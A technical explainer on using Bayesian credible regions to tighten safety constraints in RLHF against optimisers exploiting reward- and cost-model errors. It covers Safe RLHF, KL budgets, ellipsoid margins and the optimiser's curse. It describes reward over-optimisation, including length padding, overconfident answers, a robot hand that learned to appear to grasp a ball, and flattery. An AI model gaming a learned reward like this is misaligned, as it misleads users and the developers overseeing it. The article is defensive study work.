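# Can safety constraints tightened over a Bayesian credible region stop an optimiser from exploiting errors in a reward model?

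## Reward models, learned safety constraints and over-optimisation

A reward model is a function that scores how good an AI system's output is, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers fit it to the judgements of people or other AI systems because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it remains a popular way to control how language models behave, according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

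A reward model's scores are estimates, so a process that searches hard for high scores will find answers that the model overrates. Beyond some point, further search can make the answers worse while their scores keep rising, which is called over-optimisation. One proposed defence is to work out which versions of the fitted function are plausible given the data, and to accept a trained system only if it meets a safety constraint under all of them. How well this can work depends on the errors in fitted functions, and therefore on how people fit them.

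### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual raw material is a comparison. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Comparisons are simple, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a true reward r, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

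P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal rewards give an even chance.

The developer fits the function r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If 73 raters out of 100 chose A, the best-fitting difference in r is log(73/27), or about 1. In practice r is a language model that outputs a single number. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can score answers no rater has seen, but it may score them wrongly.

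The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The unknown constant doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best, but it is a problem for a safety limit, which needs a fixed zero.

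### Optimising against the reward model

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, draws n answers from the model, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters over many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before optimisation.

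Both methods move away from the reference policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over answers y drawn from the new policy π.

The KL divergence between identical policies is zero, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. If a policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

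In reinforcement learning the divergence usually appears as a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E averages over prompts x and the policy's answers y, and β is the penalty per nat. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the exact solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1 and 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a scoring error of only 0.3 shifts the odds by a factor of 20.

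A developer can also set a hard cap K, the KL budget, and maximise the learned reward among policies within K nats of the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) states the problem this way.

The penalty and the budget are both meant to keep the policy near the kind of answers that the raters judged, but both are crude. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality, and the optimiser never saw it. In their runs, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It gave no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The improvement at a given divergence also depended on the method, as reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

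### A separate model of harm

Combining helpfulness and harm into a single score means trading one against the other. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that some preferences are more natural to express as constraints than as extra terms in a reward. For instance, a driver wants to arrive as quickly as possible while driving safely.

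*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constraints of this sort to language models. Raters marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model c with the same loss, except that the more harmful answer counts as the winner and so gets the higher cost. These rankings only compare answers with each other, so they don't determine which answers should have a cost above or below zero. The safe and unsafe labels do this. Each label is treated as a comparison with an imagined borderline answer whose cost is exactly 0, with unsafe answers ranked as more harmful than the borderline answer and safe answers as less harmful.

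Their ideal constraint was c ≤ 0 for every answer the policy might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they settled for an average. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting problem compactly, with C as the threshold:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ C

Safe RLHF subtracts a weighted cost, λ · c, from the reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the cost is low enough. After three rounds of this training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that raters judged harmful had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%.

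A model can meet a limit on average cost even when some of its answers score as harmful. If nine answers in ten cost −1 and the tenth costs 5, the mean is −0.4, which meets a threshold of 0. One of the models that Liu and colleagues trained met that threshold with a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of ±16.70, so many of its individual answers must have scored as harmful. Moreover, the constraint applies only to the learned cost, which may differ from the true one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that, even for the learned cost, Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to comply.

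### How over-optimisation looks

Length is the standard example of over-optimisation. Suppose the longer answer in raters' comparisons is usually more thorough and usually wins. The fitted reward then rises with length, which is accurate enough for the answers in the data. An optimiser goes on to produce answers longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising even though the extra text is padding. Gao and colleagues describe this mechanism and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

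In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, average length rose from 737 to 1,993 tokens (word pieces) and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, answers also became about twice as long, but the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Whether this training went too far depends on which benchmark is taken to measure true quality. Experiments with a gold reward avoid this ambiguity because they choose the measure of quality in advance. In these experiments, over-optimisation is the stage at which more optimisation raises the learned score but lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found such a stage with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

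Developers have tried to correct length bias in reward models. Fein and colleagues still found it in all five models they tested, though its direction varied. An older model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, scored long answers lower even when they were correct. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, the answers got shorter, but the optimiser began exploiting a different error. The answers also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither change appeared in training without the penalty.

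A learned constraint has the same weakness, except that the optimiser gains when the cost model's score is too low, as when it scores a harmful answer as safe. A defence that needs a list of known errors will tend to miss those not yet found, so one based on uncertainty in the whole function is attractive.

### Three sources of error

Some of the error is estimation error, which comes from having finite, noisy data. In the earlier pair, A's true chance of winning is 73% and the true difference in reward is 1. With ten raters, anything from six to nine votes for A would be unsurprising, but six votes give a fitted difference of 0.4 and nine give 2.2. With a thousand raters, the fitted difference would usually be within 0.1 of the true one.

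Optimisation makes a reward model's errors worse by selecting answers that the model overrates. In the simplest model that Gao and colleagues consider, the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and noise accounts for the other 2. True quality still rises with the score on average, so this model cannot explain why true quality eventually falls under heavy optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

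The problem there is poor data support, meaning that the comparisons do not cover the answers the optimiser can reach. More data of the same kind may not help. If the longer answer was also the more thorough one in every comparison, no number of such comparisons can separate a reward for length from a reward for thoroughness. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

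Misspecification is a different fault, in which no parameter value of the model gives the true function, or the developer has assumed the wrong noise or the wrong starting beliefs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways in which Bradley–Terry fails. First, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores for the three answers can reproduce those choices. Second, raters differ from one another. In Dai and colleagues' data, agreement between raters was 69% on helpfulness and about 67% on safety. Bradley–Terry treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward, although part of it may reflect real differences in values.

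A reward model can be wrong even with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, two of which share a trait. Averaged over pairs, the raters' log-odds favour the two answers with the trait. Yet the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits infinitely many of these choices gives those two answers a lower average score than the other two.

Learned cost models can also be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that a comparison between two harmless answers still pushes one of them towards a higher cost. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above the safety threshold. This count is questionable, because Dai and colleagues' loss includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in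 proportion to the number of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues' examples are more convincing. The Safe RLHF cost model rated as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. They attribute this to sensitivity to keywords, which could also let through a harmful answer that avoids those words.

The third source of error is the labels. A reward model may predict raters' choices perfectly and still miss what people want, because raters pick what looks right to them. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions raters who reward confident wrong answers. Flattery is the most common example, though the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three preference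 datasets and found the preferred answers only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. Ties were common, the margin varied between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Experiments with a gold reward exclude this source of error, because the gold reward model generates the labels.

More comparisons reduce estimation error if they cover the relevant answers. They don't correct errors caused by a wrong formula or misleading labels, where the fitted values converge just as well but to the wrong function.

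### The proposal

Ordinary fitting returns one cost function. A Bayesian treatment returns a posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values θ after taking the data into account. A credible region is a set of parameter values that holds a stated share of that probability, such as 95%. The proposal keeps the objective of Safe RLHF and tightens the constraint:

E[c_θ(x, y)] ≤ C for every θ in the credible region

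In control engineering, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) defines a credible set of models of a physical system and requires a safety condition to hold for every model in the set. The same approach can be applied to a reward model by judging each policy by its lowest average reward under any θ in the credible region.

Requiring a safety constraint to hold for every plausible parameter value could stop an optimiser from exploiting errors in the best-fitting cost function. If a policy looks safe only because of a quirk in that function, some other plausible function will probably lack the quirk, and the policy will break the constraint under that function.

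## Tightening a constraint over a credible region

How much protection a tightened constraint gives depends on which parameter values count as plausible, and on whether the constraint must hold for all of them or only most. Definitions that sound alike can lead to safety margins that differ by a factor of twenty.

### Regions and constraints

A 95% credible region is any set R of parameter values for which

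P(θ ∈ R | data) ≥ 0.95.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) gives the same definition for any probability level. The data are fixed, and the probability describes the remaining uncertainty about θ. Many sets meet this definition at a given level. If θ is a single number whose posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, and so does the set of all values below 1.645.

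A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure that turns data into a set R(data). Here the true θ is fixed and the data vary, and the procedure must satisfy

P(R(data) contains θ | θ) ≥ 0.95, whatever the true θ is.

A frequentist confidence set guarantees coverage without a prior, whereas the guarantee from a Bayesian credible region is only as good as its prior. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains the difference with an inventory manager who uses past sales to set stock levels for many products. With a 95% confidence set, the manager can expect to run out of no more than 5% of the products that share the same true pattern of demand. With a 95% credible region, the manager can expect to run out of no more than 5% of the products that share the same sales record. The frequentist guarantee can therefore fail badly for a particular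 sales record, as long as that record is rare.

Credible regions and confidence regions are usually similar when the model is correct, has a fixed number of parameters and has plenty of data. In numerical experiments, Chan and colleagues found that their credible regions had coverage close to the stated level.

The proposed defence uses a robust constraint, which has to hold for every θ in R. A chance constraint does without a region and sets a minimum probability:

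P(E[c_θ(x, y)] ≤ C | data) ≥ 0.95.

In both cases the 95% refers to doubt about the cost function, and not to the share of answers that are harmless.

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) compares the chance constraint with two alternatives. One imposes the constraint at the posterior mean of θ. The other limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst 5% of the posterior.

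### Why a 95% region gives at least 95%

Suppose that R is a 95% credible region and that a policy meets the constraint at every θ in R. Then R lies inside the set of parameter values at which the policy is safe, so

P(policy is safe | data) ≥ P(θ ∈ R | data) ≥ 0.95.

The argument holds for any cost function, whether linear or a large neural network. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* applies it to a physical system, using one credible set for stored energy and another for the system's motion. It adds the two sets' probabilities of failure, so two 95% sets give an overall guarantee of at least 90%.

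A policy can meet the chance constraint without meeting the robust one. Suppose θ has 20 equally probable values and R contains values 1 to 19. A policy that breaks the limit only at value 7 is safe with probability 95%, so it meets the chance constraint, but it fails the robust constraint because 7 is in R. It would have passed if the developer had chosen an equally credible region that left out value 7 instead of value 20. The robust constraint is stricter because the developer fixes the region before looking at the policy.

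The robust constraint is stricter than the chance constraint, but it guarantees with at least 95% probability that all the policies it accepts are safe at once. Suppose there are 19 policies, where policy 1 breaks the limit only at value 1, policy 2 only at value 2, and so on. Each is safe with probability 95%, so the chance constraint accepts them all, yet there is a 95% chance that one of them is unsafe. The robust constraint accepts none of them. The next section discusses whether this stronger guarantee is necessary when an optimiser picks one policy out of many.

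In practice, Go and colleagues solve their chance-constrained problem by imposing a robust constraint over a sampled credible region. They draw samples from the posterior, keep a group that carries at least the required share of the probability, and impose the constraint on every sample in the group. Sampling error aside, this is stricter than the original chance constraint.

### The margin in the linear case

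The difference is easiest to measure when the cost is linear in its parameters. This is the case if the developer freezes a neural network and treats only its last layer as uncertain. Each answer then has a list of features, and its cost is the sum of those features weighted by θ. A policy's average cost is θ·x, where x now stands for the policy's average features instead of a prompt. Let b be the limit on this average, and let the posterior of θ be normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then θ·x is also normal, with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx).

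A normal variable has a 95% chance of falling below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The chance constraint is therefore

μ·x + 1.645 √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

For the robust constraint, the usual region is the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ κ².

With d parameters, the left-hand side has the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. This is the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and κ² has to be its 95% quantile. To find the worst θ in the ellipsoid, write θ = μ + Σ^(1/2)u, where the vector u has length at most κ. Then

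θ·x = μ·x + u·(Σ^(1/2)x).

This is largest when u points the same way as Σ^(1/2)x and has its full length κ. Since the length of Σ^(1/2)x is √(xᵀΣx), the constraint holds throughout the ellipsoid exactly when

μ·x + κ √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

The two constraints differ only in the tightening factor κ. The table gives κ for each requirement, and its last column shows the posterior probability that a policy that only just passes is over the limit.

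| Requirement | Parameters | κ | Probability of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint at the posterior mean | any number | 0 | 50% |
| 95% chance constraint | any number | 1.645 | 5% |
| 95% CVaR constraint | any number | 2.06 | 2% |
| 95% ellipsoid | 1 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 95% ellipsoid | 2 | 2.45 | 0.7% |
| 95% ellipsoid | 10 | 4.28 | 0.001% |
| 95% ellipsoid | 1,000 | 32.8 | about 10⁻²³⁵ |

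Suppose a policy has an estimated average cost of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the limit is 0. Its tightened cost is −0.51 under the chance constraint and −0.27 under a two-parameter ellipsoid, so it passes both. With the same estimate and standard deviation, the tightened cost under the ellipsoid rises to 0.28 with ten parameters and 8.8 with 1,000, so the policy fails in both cases. The cost rises because the ellipsoid has to be wider in every direction to hold 95% of the probability as parameters are added. For large d, its κ grows roughly as the square root of d.

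Frequentist methods lead to the same formula. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) estimates unknown linear constraints from noisy measurements and tightens them over a confidence ellipsoid. If the noise is normal and the measurement points are fixed in advance, κ comes from the chi-squared distribution as before. The paper's algorithm chooses its measurement points as it runs, so the paper uses a more general bound. With two unknown slopes, an unknown limit, 100 measurements and 95% confidence, κ is 2.8 for fixed points and about 120 under the general bound.

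### Smaller regions with the same guarantee

For a single known x, the least conservative region is the half-space of all θ for which θ·x is below its 95% quantile. This is a valid 95% credible region, and it gives κ = 1.645. But a different policy has a different x and needs a different half-space.

When the posterior is normal, a single ellipsoid with κ = 1.645 reproduces the 95% chance constraint for every x. This ellipsoid holds only 74% of the posterior probability with two parameters, and only 1.2% with ten. The ten-parameter ellipsoid therefore almost certainly misses the true θ, but enforcing the constraint over it still guarantees that each policy that satisfies it is safe with probability 95%.

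Gupta proves that, as the data grow, there is a smallest convex set that gives the required posterior probability for every constraint whose left-hand side is concave in θ, including linear constraints. Ordinary confidence regions are larger than this set by a factor of order √d, where d is the dimension of θ. For certain convex quadratic functions, the set has to be about as large as a confidence region. A neural network's output is not generally concave in all its parameters, so the smaller set can be relied on when only the last layer is Bayesian, but it is doubtful whether this extends to networks with deeper Bayesian layers.

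Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) show in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that κ = √(2 ln(1/α)) is enough, where α is the allowed probability of failure, even if the posterior is not normal, as long as its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For α = 5%, κ is 2.45, however many parameters there are.

The clearest experiments are in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019). They study an agent that collects known rewards as it moves between states, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another is unknown. The aim is to find a lower bound on a policy's total reward that is correct with 95% posterior probability. The obvious method is to build a 95% credible region for the transition probabilities and compute the policy's lowest total reward over that region.

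The conference version of the work states that this region is larger than 95% confidence requires. The reason is the same as for the 19 policies above. A credible region makes the bound hold for all policies and all value functions at once, where a value function lists the total future reward expected from each state. But the agent will follow only one policy, and its bound depends on only one value function. That function is fixed once the data are in, so the bound only needs to hold with 95% probability for that function.

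The value function depends on the region, and the best region depends on the value function, so Petrik and Russell iterate. Their algorithm starts from a guessed value function and builds the smallest set that gives a safe bound for it. It then finds the best policy for that set, which yields a new value function. If the set is not also safe for the new function, the algorithm enlarges it to cover both functions and repeats. This process may never converge, so after 100 rounds the program falls back on ordinary credible regions.

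In the simplest test, one action leads to one of five states worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the prior over the transition probabilities is uniform. Each lower bound was computed on 200 simulated datasets of each size, and it failed when it came out above the true value. A 95% bound should fail 5% of the time. The bound from the smaller sets did, while the credible-region bound never failed. In two problems with many steps, neither bound ever failed, so even the smaller sets were too cautious there. Part of this excess caution probably comes from treating each state and action separately and adding up their failure probabilities. The method also gives no frequentist guarantee.

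Lobo and colleagues compute the required percentile directly at each step instead of building a region. In their example, an agent moves to one of three states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior for the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. The worst case over an 80% credible region is a reward of 0.025. They report an 80% lower bound of 0.17 taken directly from the posterior, although an exact calculation gives 0.15. Either way, using the region gives up most of the reward that the posterior supports.

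How much this matters depends on the problem. Lobo and colleagues compared policies on an inventory task by the return each could be expected to exceed in 95% of plausible models. Their method scored 458. Credible regions scored 370 or 199, depending on the distance measure used between models, and one with distances weighted to suit the problem scored 454. On a small navigation task, all these methods scored between 67 and 69.

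### Lowering the reward

Gupta notes that an uncertain objective can be rewritten as an uncertain constraint. The developer maximises a number t subject to the constraint that the policy's average reward is at least t for every θ in R. This maximises the lowest average reward over the region. In the linear normal case, that lowest value is μ·x − κ√(xᵀΣx), with the same κ as before.

Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt, which complicates tightening the constraint. The constant can make the posterior for an answer's absolute reward very wide, even when it is clear from the data which answer is better. Measuring every reward relative to a fixed answer to the same prompt removes the constant.

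A hard-edged region is not the only way to be pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use a price instead. Let p be the posterior distribution of one answer's reward r. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

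r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

They solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter route. Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*. This leaves

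r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which economists know as an entropic risk measure.

The formula connects three rules that developers already use with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models that score the same answer. When β is very large, the adversary stays at p, and r̃ is the average of the scores. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move freely and puts all the probability on the model with the lowest score, so r̃ is that score. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. For other distributions, this variance penalty is the start of a series in powers of 1/β, and the next term depends on how skewed the distribution is.

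Hahami and colleagues illustrate the gap with an ensemble of ten models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 5 and the two give it 0, the average is 4, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a reward far below the lowest of the ten models' scores, which no weighting of those scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With few models, the exact formula tends to come out too high, and at small β a single low outlier can dominate it. The variance is also hard to estimate, and with five models the estimate's typical error is about 71%. They also stress that the formula is only as informative as the posterior it uses.

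For simplicity, they set the weight on the adversary's penalty equal to β, the weight on the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two play different roles and could take different values. This choice has a large effect on the reward, which falls by 5 points when β = 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.

The variance penalty also grows faster than the margin from an ellipsoid. Doubling the standard deviation doubles κσ but quadruples σ²/(2β). The difference comes from penalising the adversary for each nat of KL divergence from p instead of limiting the total. If p is normal and the adversary may use up to ε nats without penalty, the lowest average reward it can reach is μ − √(2ε) · σ, so a limit of 1.35 nats corresponds to κ = 1.645. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) obtains a similar result for small KL limits in general, with a worst case that is approximately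 a weighted sum of the posterior mean and standard deviation.

Bayesian reasoning does not require pessimism. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should use the posterior mean. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating RLHF as inference with no adversary. Under that formula, uncertainty raises an answer's reward.

### Safe answers can still be overrated

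A tightened cost constraint and a pessimistic reward protect against different errors. Consider two possible outputs, both certain to be safe, whose rewards have independent normal posteriors:

| Output | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | 95% lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.07 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 3 |

Both outputs pass the cost constraint however much the developer tightens it, because their costs are certain. The optimiser then picks A, which has the higher estimated reward, and gets a true reward of 1. If it instead ranks outputs by the 95% lower bounds on their rewards, it picks B and gets a true reward of 3. Here, any κ above 0.8 switches the choice to B.

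The example assumes that the estimate for A is wrong, but under the developer's posterior, A has a 74% chance of being the better output. If A's true reward were 5, a pessimistic optimiser would still choose B and get 2 points less true reward than it would from A.

In the work of Go and colleagues and Usmanova and colleagues, the uncertain parameters appear only in the constraints, so tightening the constraints deals with all of the parameter uncertainty. Safe RLHF has a learned reward as well as a learned cost. Padding an answer to please a reward model that favours length does no harm in the sense that the cost model measures, and a tighter limit on harm will not remove it. To guard against both kinds of error, a developer needs a region R₁ for the reward parameters and a region R₂ for the cost parameters:

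maximise [lowest E[r_θ(x, y)] over θ in R₁] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[c_θ(x, y)] ≤ C for every θ in R₂.

If each region holds 95% of its posterior, the chosen policy's reward bound and its safety limit both hold with probability at least 90%. Using 97.5% regions raises this to 95% but widens the margin on each.

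## Why a correct posterior survives selection by an optimiser

An optimiser searches through many policies and returns the one that looks best, often partly by luck. If the posterior is correct, a larger search is no more likely to return a policy whose safety margin fails, even when the margin fails for one policy in twenty and the search covers thousands. This holds only under strict conditions, and small mistakes in the prior matter much more after a long search than before it.

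### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for decisions in general. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 1,000 such projects, the expected shortfall is 3.24. The shortfall is smaller when the projects' true values are far apart, because the best project then tends to have the highest estimate even without a favourable error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper changed the figures for this effect but not its direction.

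The Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior over the projects' values, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. If the prior is right, the chosen project is worth, on average, its posterior mean.

### The argument, premise by premise

The same reasoning applies to a safety constraint. Let D be the data, θ the true parameter value and π̂ the policy that the optimiser returns. The argument has four premises:

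1. The prior and the model of the data are right.
2. The posterior takes all the relevant data into account.
3. The optimiser's choice depends only on D and on random numbers unrelated to θ.
4. The developer accepts π̂ only if P(π̂ is safe | D) is at least 0.95, and calculates this probability exactly.

It follows from the third premise that, once D is known, the choice of policy carries no further information about θ:

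P(θ | D, π̂) = P(θ | D).

An accepted policy is therefore safe with probability at least 95%, however many policies the optimiser searched. If a developer repeated the whole process in many worlds drawn from the prior, at least 95% of the accepted policies would be safe.

A chance constraint is therefore enough for the 19 policies in the previous section, and they don't need a robust one. There is a 95% chance that one of them is unsafe, but the data don't indicate which one, so whichever policy the optimiser returns is safe with probability 95%.

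An adversary who knew θ could return the unsafe policy whenever there was one, and the probability of safety would fall from 95% to 5%. The robust constraint covers all accepted policies at once, so it protects against even this adversary. Its wider margin is worth having if information about θ might reach the optimiser by some route other than D. For instance, a developer might choose among the accepted policies by how long real users keep chatting. If harmful answers keep people chatting longer, this choice favours unsafe policies, which the posterior doesn't reflect. Pretraining is another possible route. The policy starts as a language model trained on far more text than the cost model's comparisons contain, so its parameters may hold information about harm that D lacks.

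### Dawid's selection paradox

Many statisticians find it odd that selection makes no difference to a Bayesian posterior. Philip Dawid examined the puzzle in 1994, and *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) restates it for drug screening. A laboratory measures the effects of ten drugs and picks the one with the highest result. A frequentist corrects the estimate for that drug to account for the selection. A Bayesian with a standard prior gives the same estimate as if the laboratory had named the drug in advance.

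Senn simulated 1,000 experiments with ten drugs each. The true effects had variance 1 and the measurement errors had variance 4, so Bayes' rule implies that the expected true effect rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of measured effect. Senn took one drug at random from half of the experiments and the drug with the highest measurement from the other half. The estimated rise was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so a given measurement implied about the same expected true effect in both groups.

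This happens because the prior assumes so much. Anyone who states a normal prior with a known mean and variance is claiming knowledge that would otherwise take measurements of thousands of drugs, so the other nine drugs in the experiment can add nothing to it. *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (Senn, 2012) describes such priors as "infinitely informative about themselves", even when they are vague about any one drug.

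The other drugs matter once the analyst is less sure of the prior. Senn supposes that drugs in the same chemical class share part of their effect. The best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others in its class average 1, and the error variance is 0.5. If the drugs' effects are independent, the estimate for the best drug is 2. With 100 drugs in the class, Senn's formula gives 1.0 if they all have the same true effect, 1.7 if differences within the class account for a quarter of the prior variance, and 2.2 if they account for three-quarters. With only one drug, this proportion would not affect the estimate.

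Dawid made the same point in a comment on Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, writing that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, especially by optimising. Senn's post also shows why the posterior must include all the data. Suppose an analyst splits 200 measurements of one drug at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest average. A Bayesian who sees only that group has to correct for how it was chosen, because the other 180 measurements concern the same drug.

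### Bounds that hold for every candidate

Frequentists avoid needing a prior by requiring bounds that hold for all candidates at once. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish this uniform guarantee, which limits the probability that the bound fails for even one decision, from a pointwise guarantee, which limits that probability for each decision separately. Only the uniform guarantee covers the decision that an optimiser picks.

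For a list of n candidates, the simplest uniform guarantee allows each one an error probability of 5%/n, so the probability of any error is at most 5%. If the errors are normal, the margin is 3.89 standard errors for 1,000 candidates and 5.33 for a million. Kim and Jang (2026) use this approach in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* to choose among maintenance schedules or courses of medical treatment. The penalty for their guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the list has to be finite.

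Reinforcement learning searches a continuous range of policies, too many to list. Scheffé's method, published in 1953, gives bounds that hold simultaneously for every linear combination of d unknown parameters, and therefore for every policy when the cost is linear in θ. With normal errors of known size, its κ equals that of the 95% ellipsoid in the previous section, so it grows with the number of parameters but not with the length of the search. A Bayesian whose posterior is right needs only the smaller κ of the chance constraint.

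Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, note that Bayesian decision theory can handle choices made after seeing the data without extra correction, but cannot offer error guarantees that hold without a prior.

### What a wrong prior does to the best candidate

A small example shows how much depends on the prior. Each candidate has a true value θ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score x is θ plus independent noise from the same distribution. With the right prior, the posterior for θ has mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% lower bound is

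x/2 − 1.645 × 0.707 = x/2 − 1.163.

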